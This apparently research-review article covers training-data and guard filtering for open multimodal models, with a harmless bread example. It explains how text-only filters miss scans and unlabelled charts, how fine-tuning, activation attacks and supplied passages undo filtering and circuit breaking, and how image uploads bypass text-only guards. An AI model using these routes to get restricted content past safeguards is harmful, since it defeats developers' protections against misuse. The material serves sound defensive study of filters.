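# Content filtering for open multimodal models that read figures, tables and scanned pages

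## How models read page images and where content filters sit

In AI development, content filtering means keeping chosen material out of a model's training data, or out of its inputs and outputs once people use it. Developers filter, for instance, knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Restricted content is any material a developer has decided its model should not learn or supply, even if it is public elsewhere.

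Most of these are text-only filters, which check machine-readable text but not pixels. Many current models are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, so a user can ask them questions about a photographed page or a chart. The filter and the model can therefore receive quite different content from the same document. This mismatch matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run privately and modify, because a developer who finds a gap in the filtering after release cannot recall the copies.

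### One page, three files

An invented page about bread reports a trial in which dough doubled in size after 190 minutes at 20 °C, 140 minutes at 24 °C, 105 minutes at 28 °C and 85 minutes at 32 °C. Two paragraphs of prose explain why the results matter to bakers. In this example, a developer has put rising times on its list of restricted content, and the page appears in three different files.

The first file was exported from a word processor as a PDF, with the results in a table. It has a text layer, which contains machine-readable characters that a program can extract. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for open models, built a training set from PDFs. Its account of that work, *FinePDFs*, describes the format as a series of drawing commands, such as placing a character or drawing a line. Nothing in the file identifies a table. According to *Extract Text from a PDF*, a manual page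 for the Python library pypdf, a table is typically just text at fixed positions, in the worst case placed one letter at a time. An extractor may therefore return "28" and "105" on different lines, but a filter that searches for words still gets the words.

The second file is a scan of a printed page, saved as a picture inside a PDF. A plain scan has no text layer, and an extractor's output "may be minimal or visually empty", according to the pypdf manual. Some scanners run character recognition and store the resulting text behind the picture. Such a file looks like a plain scan but has a text layer, which includes the recognition software's mistakes.

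In the third file, the author has replaced the table with a line chart that has no printed values. The prose is still stored as text, and the axis labels may be too, if the charting software wrote them as characters. The value 105 appears nowhere in the extracted text, although anyone who looks at the chart can read it off roughly. When Hugging Face extracted text at scale, it found that such charts left strings of letters, tick labels and isolated numbers with no sentence around them. The team treated these as noise and dropped picture annotations in which fewer than 80% of the characters were alphabetic.

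| File | Text that reaches a text-only filter | Visible in the page image |
|---|---|---|
| PDF with a text layer, results in a table | Prose and all eight numbers, possibly out of their rows | Everything |
| Scan without a text layer | Nothing, or nearly nothing | Everything |
| PDF with the results only in a chart | Prose, perhaps axis labels, none of the four rising times | Prose and plotted points |

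The filter's default then determines what happens to each page. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on filtered text and documented their filter in detail. Its first stage counts terms from a blocklist. A document with fewer than two stays in the training set without further review. In the fuller version of the pipeline, a document with two or more goes to a classifier that judges the meaning of the text. If the blocklist held "dough" and "yeast", a filter of this design would flag the table page, and probably the chart page too because of its prose. It would keep the scan, because an empty string contains no listed terms.

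That default was harmless for O'Brien and colleagues because their text-only models received the same string as the filter, so a model could learn nothing from a page that yielded no text. A vision-language model can receive the page image while the filter still receives an empty string.

### From pixels to words

*OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of optical character recognition (OCR) by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes how vision-language models are usually built. A page passes through a vision encoder, then a projector, then a language model.

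Software first turns the page into an image of a size the encoder accepts and cuts it into small squares called patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open-weight model family from Google, uses images of 896 by 896 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which makes a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what the patch contains. The encoder is a transformer, a kind of network that combines information from different patches, so when a letter is split between two patches, the vector for each half also reflects the other half.

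Processing four thousand vectors per image would take the language model a lot of computation, so Gemma 3 averages neighbouring vectors down to a 16 by 16 grid of 256 "visual tokens". Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If the long side of an A4 sheet fills the image, that square is just under two centimetres across on paper, and roughly one vector has to represent all the print in it. The projector then converts the visual tokens to the format the language model uses for words. The model writes text one token at a time, as any language model does, conditioning each choice on the visual tokens, the user's question and the text so far.

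Designs differ mainly in how much detail survives this compression. *LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026) presents an open one-billion-parameter model that keeps the page's proportions, allows up to 1,540 pixels on the longer edge and merges patches only two by two. The encoders compared in *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) average between 196 and 4,096 visual tokens per image. Li and colleagues point out that earlier encoders, built to recognise scenes at 224 to 384 pixels, could miss small characters or the thin lines in a table. Model size is less of an obstacle, since the document reader in *Identify, Locate, Link* (2026) has 256 million parameters, few enough to run on a personal device. Models may not always need a separate encoder either, as *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) examines models trained without one.

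Character recognition machines of the 1950s compared the shape of each character with stored templates. Later systems used a chain of specialised components. One found the regions of a page that held text, another recognised the characters in each region, and others restored the layout. If the first component missed a paragraph, the later ones could not recover it. Such a chain usually returns text with its page coordinates, so a person can check each word against the place it came from.

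Because a vision-language model generates its transcript, it may fall back on what usually comes next in similar documents when the image is blurred or the layout is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues list invented text and phantom table rows among the reported errors, alongside omissions. A transcript can therefore read smoothly and still be wrong. For the bread page, the model might add a fifth row, at 36 °C, that isn't in the original table.

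The change also affects where a filter can be placed. The older chain always produces a transcript before any later step uses the page's content, so a text-only filter can inspect that transcript. A vision-language model can transcribe a page, but it can also answer a question such as "how long at 28 degrees?" directly from the picture, without first writing a transcript.

### Transcribing, rebuilding and estimating

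Transcription means turning an image of a page, table or chart into text or structured data. Li and colleagues say the output should contain everything visible within the chosen area, and each element of it should be verifiable from the image. The work this takes varies considerably with what is on the page.

A transcript of running prose needs the right characters in the right order, but a transcript of a table must also preserve the relations between cells. For example, "28" and "105" are of little use unless 105 is in the row that begins with 28. Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini (2026) test for this in *The OLMOCR Project* with pass-or-fail checks on relative position, such as whether the cell with one value is to the right of the cell with a given name. They prefer these checks to counting wrong characters because two transcripts can show the same table with different formatting code, while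 a transcript with one value in the wrong column can score almost perfectly by character count.

When a chart doesn't print its values, the reader has to estimate them because there are no characters to copy. Researchers call this task chart data extraction or derendering. *SALSA* (2026), which describes a software assistant for reviewing literature, offers two ways of doing it. The first is to calibrate pixels against the axis. Suppose the bread chart's tick for 100 minutes sits at pixel row 400 and its tick for 200 minutes at row 200. Each pixel is then worth half a minute, and a point at row 390 reads as 100 + (400 − 390) × 0.5 = 105 minutes. An error of four pixels changes the answer by two minutes. The second is to pass the figure to a vision-language model and take the numbers it writes, which is simpler but leaves no intermediate steps for a user to correct.

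Charts with the values printed on the bars are much easier to read, since the task is closer to copying than to estimating. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) observes that a common benchmark contains many such charts, so a good score on it may not carry over to unlabelled curves. *ParseBench* (2026) calls converting a chart into a table inherently imprecise, in both values and granularity, because a continuous line does not determine how many points the table should have.

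These differences matter to a developer who plans to transcribe scans and then filter the transcripts. The model of Taghadouini and colleagues writes a placeholder wherever a page contains an embedded picture. Given a scan of the bread page with the chart, it should transcribe the prose and replace the chart with a placeholder. A text-only filter could then judge the prose but not the rising times, which appear only in the chart.

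### Where the filters sit

A training-data filter acts first, removing material before the developer trains a model on it. The filter of O'Brien and colleagues is one example. Its input depends on the software that turned files into text. Hugging Face trained a small classifier to predict which PDFs need character recognition, sent those to a vision-language model and processed the rest with a parser that needs less computation. Poznanski and colleagues render each page as an image and have a seven-billion-parameter model transcribe it. A filter placed after either process would receive text even from many scans. Outsiders can check very little about the images that go directly into training a general vision-language model because, as Li and colleagues note, developers generally do not disclose what share of that material consists of documents.

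In refusal training, which comes later, the developer trains the model on examples in which it declines certain requests. This changes how the model responds to those requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them may well remain in the weights. The last filter is a guard model, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs while the main model is in use. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can run a guard on every request and update the guard quickly.

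External filters and refusal training are both easier to defeat once users can download the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call external input and output filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The user can run the main model without the filters. Refusal training stays with the downloaded model because it is part of the weights, but it is vulnerable to tampering, which means changing a released model's weights or internal activations to undo a safeguard. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples. According to Casper and colleagues, users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

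Training-data filtering can't be switched off in a finished model. If the bread page was left out of the training data, no setting will restore the rising times, and a person who wants them has to supply them. One way is to fine-tune the model on the missing material. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make it onerous. The other way is to give the model the source along with the question. Researchers use closed-book tests to measure what a model can answer unaided, and open-book tests to measure what it can answer when given the source passage or page, which can be a scan if the model is a vision-language model.

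### Measuring a filter

A test made of real hazardous instructions would be dangerous to circulate, so researchers test proxy knowledge, which is harmless knowledge close to a hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues use WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. In the bread example, a proxy test might ask about yeast and flour but not rising times. A model that fails the test probably lacks the restricted knowledge too, though this is an inference. O'Brien and colleagues say that the benchmark does not directly measure dangerous capability, which may also require skills such as reasoning over images.

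The two basic measures of the filter itself are recall, the share of restricted items it catches, and precision, the share of removed items that were restricted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection of 10,000 pages contains 200 restricted ones, and that a filter removes 300 pages, of which 150 are restricted. Its recall is 150/200, or 75%, and its precision is 150/300, or 50%. Raising recall tends to lower precision, because a looser rule for removal catches more restricted pages but also removes more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err towards removing too much.

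A filter's measured recall depends heavily on which pages are counted. Suppose a collection has 200 restricted pages, 40 of which are scans without a text layer, and the filter lets through every page from which it receives no text. It can catch at most 160 of the restricted pages, so its recall cannot exceed 80%. If it catches 150, its recall is 75%. An auditor who sampled only pages with extractable text would leave out the 40 scans and report a recall of 150/160, or about 94%.

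## What removing text from training data has achieved

The most detailed public test of training-data filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit that builds open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It was released in August 2025 and later published at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Several large developers had already mentioned filtering hazardous text out of their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they judged the result. O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without the filter, so they could attribute any difference between the models to the missing text.

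### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The team started from 24,453 papers that the makers of the WMDP-Bio test had collected as examples of proxy knowledge. A language model extracted key terms from these papers, which produced a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. Checking documents against a list takes little computation, and 91.58% of the documents in the main training set contained too few listed terms to need further checking. For the rest, the team trained ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier, on 198,184 labelled documents to tell proxy material from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the models.

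Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion came from general web text. The last 50 billion were for an "annealing" phase, in which developers give a nearly finished model a larger share of instructive and specialised material. The strong filter used only the blocklist in both phases and dropped every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining text the same way but used the classifier for the final decision on annealing text, which removed 4.96% of those documents. The filtered models trained on some of their text twice to keep the amount of training equal.

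Multiple-choice scores can mislead, because a model can often pick the right option without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing. The team therefore built two harder versions. The first keeps the 868 questions that remained after they removed every question three other models could guess from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions and hides the list of options, so the model must assign a probability to each answer separately.

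With the options hidden, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice format, they also scored lower than the unfiltered model, but higher than the models that the team had treated with circuit breaking, a rival safeguard explained below. Tests of broad knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no apparent net loss outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues are slightly more guarded on EleutherAI's blog, where they report that the strong filter somewhat reduced scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, while the weak filter brought WMDP-Bio scores close to chance without a notable loss elsewhere. They were surprised that the loss was so small, given that the blocklist discarded roughly a tenth of the data, and came to see filtering too little as a more common problem than filtering too much.

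### What tampering recovered

For an open release, the effects of filtering also have to last when people try to retrain the model. The most direct attack is to fine-tune it on the kind of text the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues did this with papers from the collection that the exam questions draw on, for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and 305 million tokens, more than in any of the earlier studies they compared. Scores rose for every model, but the filtered models still finished noticeably below the unfiltered baseline. The model with circuit breaking returned to the baseline after a small amount of the same training.

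Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text that contained no restricted material was also enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. An attacker could therefore remove circuit breaking without any biology data, and a company adapting the model to its own documents could remove it by accident.

Another attack distorted the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt, without changing its weights. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores more than the team had expected, but it failed when the answer options were hidden. The team suspects the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would explain why it worked in only one format.

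O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not much protection in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run a few thousand more. They claim only "tamper-resistance" and do not expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard costs under $100, since one run took roughly ten hours on a single high-end chip. The estimate assumes that this run restores what the filter had removed, but O'Brien and colleagues still measured a gap at the end of it, so the figure is better read as the cost of the attack than of a full recovery. It also assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text, which may well cost more to assemble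 than the computing.

### Open-book questions and circuit breaking

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it into the weights. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the proxy papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Without the abstract, the filtered models scored near chance. With it, they came close to the unfiltered model, so they could still use the information when given it. Putting the abstract in the prompt is roughly equivalent to giving the model a search tool that always finds the right page.

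O'Brien and colleagues note that the finding may matter less than it seems, because a person with the right search tool could read the results without a model. That seems fair for facts that anyone can look up and understand, but it is less convincing when the user has the page and needs help understanding it.

Circuit breaking disrupts a model's processing whenever it turns to an unwanted subject, whether the facts come from the model's weights or from the prompt. As a model processes text, each layer produces vectors of activations, which later layers use. The method adds small sets of trainable weights at several layers. It trains them to leave the vectors unchanged on harmless text and, on text about the unwanted subject, to make each vector perpendicular to the one the original model would have produced. For example, suppose the original vector was (3, 0) and a later layer detects the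 subject from the first number. After training, the vector might be (0, 3), so that layer would receive a zero. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a variant that trains the model while an adversary disturbs its activations, and it performed about as well.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resist the open-book questions. It also helped against two attacks that filtering alone had handled less well: distorting the model's activations and prompting it with several worked examples. The combination improved resistance to fine-tuning slightly at best.

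The team then both fine-tuned the models and gave them the passage. None of the defences they tested withstood this combined attack, including filtering together with circuit breaking. Each attack probably defeated the defence that would have stopped the other, since fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and the passage supplies the information that filtering removed.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information. They had a language model rewrite the proxy papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and mixed the results into the annealing data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They guess that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions, even though the facts were wrong.

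### Later studies of text models

All the models in *Deep Ignorance* were the same size, which leaves open whether filtering weakens as models grow. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained text models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They aimed to remove medicine while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. They compared dropping whole documents with a finer method, in which a classifier marks the medical words inside each document. The finer method has two versions, neither of which trains the model to predict the marked words. One leaves the words in place as context, and the other replaces them with a blank.

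The largest model trained with medical words blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and lost no ability outside biology and medicine, though blanking out words slightly reduced scores in biology.

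Resistance to fine-tuning was less impressive. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered one, and compared filtering with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a chosen ability. At the largest size, models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as unlearned models, while those trained with words blanked out needed 13 times as many. In *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents, the advantage over post-training methods was more than tenfold.

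Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report lower figures still. They removed the most medical fifth of the text from the training data of a model with about one billion parameters. After fine-tuning on just 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. As a remedy, they propose adjusting the weights at regular intervals during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents. This raised the required fine-tuning about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, with limited damage to its performance on other subjects. They acknowledge that this is still small, at about 0.010% of the tokens used in pretraining.

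In Glarou and Jaggi's study 0.10 million tokens were enough for recovery, while 305 million fell short in *Deep Ignorance*. The models and subjects differ, but the way each study measured recovery probably accounts for part of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi count a model as recovered when it predicts unseen medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does, and it can make progress on that by picking up the vocabulary and style of such papers. *Deep Ignorance* used questions with factual answers. A developer who wants to know whether a filter has removed particular facts needs questions of that kind, and the token counts from the two studies aren't comparable.

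### Where filtering has achieved less

The largest model with a published comparison is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused the hazard filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general scores but without these cuts to its biology data. They first trained both models to answer everything, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. The biology scores of gpt-oss were in line with its general ability, but should have been lower if the cuts had worked.

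Casper and colleagues count this as a case of ineffective filtering and suggest that much depends on how a developer carries it out. The comparison is weak evidence because the two models are different products and nobody trained an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss to compare it with. Halving a dataset is also much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because a fact that appears in twenty documents will probably still appear in ten. OpenAI has not said how much text its hazard filter removed. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model stayed below the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk even after OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible. That result reflects the model's overall ability, so it doesn't show how much filtering contributed.

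Filtering toxic text out of training data can make later attempts to reduce a model's toxicity less effective. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the amount of toxic text in the training data. Models trained on more of it produced more toxic output at first, but standard techniques for reducing toxicity then worked better on them. These models also classified toxic text more accurately, and their internal representation of toxicity was less entangled with other features. However, too much toxic text could make the models harder to steer.

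In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) lowered the success rate of attacks on a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 38.8% to 8.4%. They filtered harmful text from the training data, but they also rewrote harmful pages as educational material, added dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests and inserted warning tags, so the drop cannot be attributed to filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from this project and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones. Prompts with several worked examples could also elicit harmful behaviour from the filtered versions.

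Filtering has also had limited success in models that learn from DNA or protein sequences. Developers often release these models with open weights, and some exclude virus data from training as a precaution. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how robust that exclusion was and concluded that filtering may not be enough on its own.

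Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that fine-tuning restored a filtered model's ability to predict the excluded kind of sequence within 50 steps, in less than an hour on one chip. Even before fine-tuning, a simple statistical readout of the model's hidden layers predicted the effects of mutations about as well as an unfiltered protein model. These predictions were poor, with a correlation of only about 0.2 with measured effects, which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse.

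Those experiments did not include a version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, so they could not show how much the filter had achieved initially. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison for a different model family. They trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 from scratch, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At the smallest size, the filter made little difference. As the models grew, the correlation between their predictions and the measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved almost equally. The filter therefore mainly affected performance on viral proteins, and its effect increased with scale, as Rathi and Radford had found for text.

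The filtering was also cheap to undo. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once, which makes the differences between sizes less certain. They also left out the cost of finding the data, on the grounds that most of the relevant sequences are public.

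### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation for this mixed record. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are general tendencies that don't depend on particular facts, so a model can pick them up from many sources. It may even need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it.

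Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained on little toxic text may have trouble recognising toxic sentences because they mostly use ordinary words it has seen elsewhere. A model trained with medical text filtered out has hardly seen medical vocabulary, so it can recognise that vocabulary as unfamiliar. Their refusal experiment fits this account, at least for the finer method, which blanks out medical words. After the same refusal training, the model filtered this way refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more ordinary requests. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

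The explanation fits the toxicity results, but O'Brien and colleagues devised it partly to account for them, so those results aren't independent support. The medical studies are a better test because they used models and a subject that *Deep Ignorance* had not covered, and filtering did suppress a body of precise knowledge in them. The gpt-oss comparison seems to count against the explanation, since biology is the sort of knowledge that filtering should remove. OpenAI's mild filtering could explain this result, but that is a guess without figures for what the company removed.

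The sequence models are harder to reconcile with this explanation. What ESM-2 learns about viral proteins is as precise as any fact in a biology paper, and it comes from an easily identified part of the data. Filtering suppressed this knowledge, as the explanation predicts, but fine-tuning restored it for less than $80. The estimated computing bill for the attack on *Deep Ignorance* was also under $100, so the text filter isn't clearly more durable than the protein filter when measured by the cost of undoing it. The text filter was more durable than the post-training safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested beside it, but Maiwald and colleagues made no such comparison for proteins. The larger difference may be in the data an attacker needs, which is freely available for proteins and, one hopes, scarcer for hazardous instructions.

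The work on Evo 2 suggests a second qualification, which is that a model may be able to infer part of the missing material if the remaining data contains close relatives of what the developer removed. Casper and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering works better on entire fields of science or engineering than on niche topics. Maiwald and colleagues' results only partly fit this. Removing a narrow group of viruses mostly affected results for that group, which suggests that their models could not infer much about it from the rest. On balance, the evidence supports filtering when the knowledge is in recognisable documents and can't be inferred from others. There is much less evidence about how long a model will lack that knowledge once an attacker has the documents.

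### The missing test with images

The language models in *Deep Ignorance* and the medical studies took only text. O'Brien and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave multimodal, larger and more capable models to future work. Casper and colleagues also list how to extend data curation to other modalities and larger models as an open problem in the field.

The 2026 replications have not answered this question. The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters in Rathi and Radford's study and about one billion in Glarou and Jaggi's. Maiwald and colleagues cite work by Roland and colleagues on language models of up to 5 billion parameters, which again found that filtering has a greater effect on larger models. All of these models are smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the original study, and none of this work measured how filtering affects a model that learns from images of pages.

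The closed-book results therefore apply only partly to vision-language models, because they show the effect of filtering when the filter can read everything the model learns from. If page images enter the training data without a filter that can examine them, the model might learn from a scan what the filter removed from the text. Nobody has yet measured how much a model would learn this way. The open-book result probably applies more directly, because a filtered model that can read a photographed page accurately should handle it much like a typed passage.

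## Three routes from a page image to restricted content

A page image that a text-only filter misses causes harm only if someone later gets an answer the developer meant to keep out of the model. This could happen in three main ways. In the training route, a developer trains a multimodal model on images that the filter passed. In the transcription route, someone uses an open model to turn documents into text, then gives the text to another model. In the upload route, a user uploads a picture of a page to a hosted service that checks only typed words. Researchers have measured separate steps, mostly with harmless material, but no published experiment follows any of these routes from the page image to a restricted answer.

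### The training route

The training route can work without anyone intending harm. It can begin when a dataset stores a picture apart from the text that would have led a filter to remove it, and datasets of scientific figures are often built this way. In *BIOMEDICA*, Lozano, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe one that they built from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Their software extracted 24,076,288 image-caption pairs from 6,042,494 articles. Plots and charts make up 57% of the images, or more than 13 million. BIOMEDICA is a general scientific resource, cited here because of its structure.

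The median caption in the collection is 64 tokens long. The median article has 10,306 tokens, according to a companion paper, *A Large-Scale Vision-Language Dataset Derived from Open Scientific Literature* (Lozano, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A filter given only the caption therefore has less than 1% of the article's text.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a filter flags any text with two or more listed terms, and one token in a thousand in papers about bread is a listed term, scattered at random. A paper of median length would contain about ten listed terms, so the filter would almost certainly flag it, but it would flag only about one in 500 captions of median length. Real captions probably use technical terms more densely. If one token in twenty were a listed term, the filter would flag about five in six of those captions. It would still pass a chart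 of dough rising times captioned "Results at four temperatures".

Each BIOMEDICA record keeps the article's full text, so a developer could filter whole articles before taking any pairs from them. The pairs are separated from that text when training begins. Lozano and colleagues trained versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions, on only the images and up to 77 tokens of each caption. Earlier datasets drawn from the same archive included images and captions but not the article text. Lozano and colleagues' comparison lists no metadata fields for one of these, which has 1.65 million pairs, so a developer who started from it might have to trace each figure back to its article before filtering.

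A model doesn't necessarily learn the contents of every image in its training data. Most vision-language models learn by predicting text, with the image as an aid. A model can predict the text "Results at four temperatures" without reading from the image that the dough took 105 minutes at 28 °C, so training does little to make it store that number. Training would do more if the model had to produce a full transcript, or an answer containing "105". But then the number would be in machine-readable text, where a text-only filter could find it. One risk is therefore that a developer filters the source documents but not the transcripts or questions it generates from the images.

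Another route is training a model to generate images as well as text, because the model then has to produce the picture itself. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) tested whether models can learn facts this way. The training prompts named an entity and described a scene, but the fact being tested appeared only in the image the model was learning to generate. When the researchers later asked for the fact in writing, without an image, the models answered some of the questions correctly. How much they had learned varied substantially between models and between kinds of knowledge. Extra training that interleaved images with text increased this transfer from images to written answers more than extra training on text alone.

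The evidence for models that only read images is mixed. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained models to name people from either a picture or a written description, then tested them with the other. Knowledge transferred incompletely in both directions, but better from images to text than the reverse. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of knowledge about different cultures, found the opposite pattern. Training on written questions raised accuracy on image questions by 16.15% on average, while training on image questions raised accuracy on written ones by between 1.18% and 8.60%, depending on the model. Its test questions came from a separate set, so these gains may partly reflect practice with the format rather than memory of particular facts.

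Neither study concerned numbers printed on a page. *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (2024) comes closer, as it examined three models trained to answer questions about images of documents. The researchers could sometimes extract sensitive information that had appeared in only one training example. However, such training normally pairs each page with a written answer, so the models had probably also seen the information as text. These studies make it plausible that a model could learn restricted facts from images, but they give no basis for estimating how much it would learn from a scanned table or an unlabelled chart.

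### The transcription route

The developer's training-data filter does not affect the transcription route, because someone else produces the text after the model's release. That person needs the right documents, transcripts accurate enough to rely on, and a second model that can use them, which can be text-only. They can put a transcript in the second model's prompt or fine-tune the model on a collection of transcripts. In the open-book tests, which also supplied text in the prompt, filtered models did almost as well as unfiltered ones.

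Lozano and colleagues showed in a harmless setting that supplying documents can improve a model's performance. They connected four models to a searchable index of the BIOMEDICA articles and asked 50 clinician-verified questions based on medical guidelines. Access to the articles improved performance by an average of 36.22%. The articles did not need to be transcribed, because PubMed Central supplies the full text of every article in the collection as a structured file. A model that reads page images therefore gives a person no additional access to the prose of recent open-access papers. It can help only with figures and with documents that exist solely as scans.

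Figures can contain much that a text search misses. Hanspers, Riutta and colleagues (2020), in *Pathway information extracted from 25 years of pathway figures*, ran character recognition on 64,643 published diagrams of molecular pathways, which show how genes and proteins affect one another. The software found an average of 18.9 human genes per figure, while a standard text-mining tool found 3.4 per paper in the text of the same papers. Both averages exclude figures or papers in which no genes were found. About half of the 13,464 distinct genes in the figures did not appear in the text of any of the papers. The real difference may well be smaller, because the team used different software for figures and text, and 3.4 seems low for a whole paper about a molecular pathway. *WikiPathways 2024*, an account of a pathway database, reports that the figure project has since grown to more than 100,000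 figures and 4.4 million mentions of genes.

### What the data would cost

O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may become the main obstacle for anyone trying to fine-tune dangerous knowledge back into a filtered model. The computing is cheap, but they argue that the data is not, pointing out that the WMDP datasets and evaluations cost over $200,000 to make. They suggest that an attacker's collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert input. Hazardous material could be even harder to assemble than the fairly harmless proxy papers.

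The original source, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), attributes the sum only to its 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, or about $48 per question. Specialists based the questions on scenarios of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. For biology and chemistry, two more experts considered whether each question was too sensitive to publish.

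The collections of documents probably cost much less. The team reused the papers behind its biology questions, and for cybersecurity it gathered passages by keyword search and had a language model screen them. The $200,000 is therefore a poor estimate of what a training set would cost, though it shows that expert judgement is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that it is poorly understood how the effort spent on such a dataset affects fine-tuning results.

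An open model that reads pages reduces only the work of turning them into text. Someone still has to find the documents, judge whether they are correct and choose the ones that matter. In the pathway project, for example, an image search returned 235,081 figures, many of which did not show molecular pathways. A domain expert classified 15,406 of them by hand to train software to sort the rest. At a hypothetical ten seconds per figure, that would be about 43 hours of expert time. The trained classifier reached a precision and recall of about 92%.

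This also shows how selection can take less work. Once an expert has labelled enough examples, a classifier can extend those judgements to many more documents, so the expert's work does not grow in proportion to the collection. But a group without an expert has no reliable labels to start from and may not notice when a transcript is wrong or out of date.

Turning a figure into something usable can take further work. Character recognition finds the names of genes in a diagram, but a pathway model also has to record how they interact. *WikiPathways 2024* reports that curators had turned just over two dozen of the more than 100,000 figures in the collection into complete, annotated models. More capable vision-language models may reduce this work as well, but someone would still have to check their output against the original figure.

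### The upload route

In the upload route, the user photographs a page they already have, uploads the picture and asks a question such as "What does this table show?" A guard that checks only typed text passes this question, although it might have flagged the same table pasted in as text. The route succeeds only if the model can read the image, neither its refusal training nor any image check stops it, and no output filter blocks the answer. Since the model replies in text, even a text-only filter could catch restricted content in the answer if the operator applied it to outputs.

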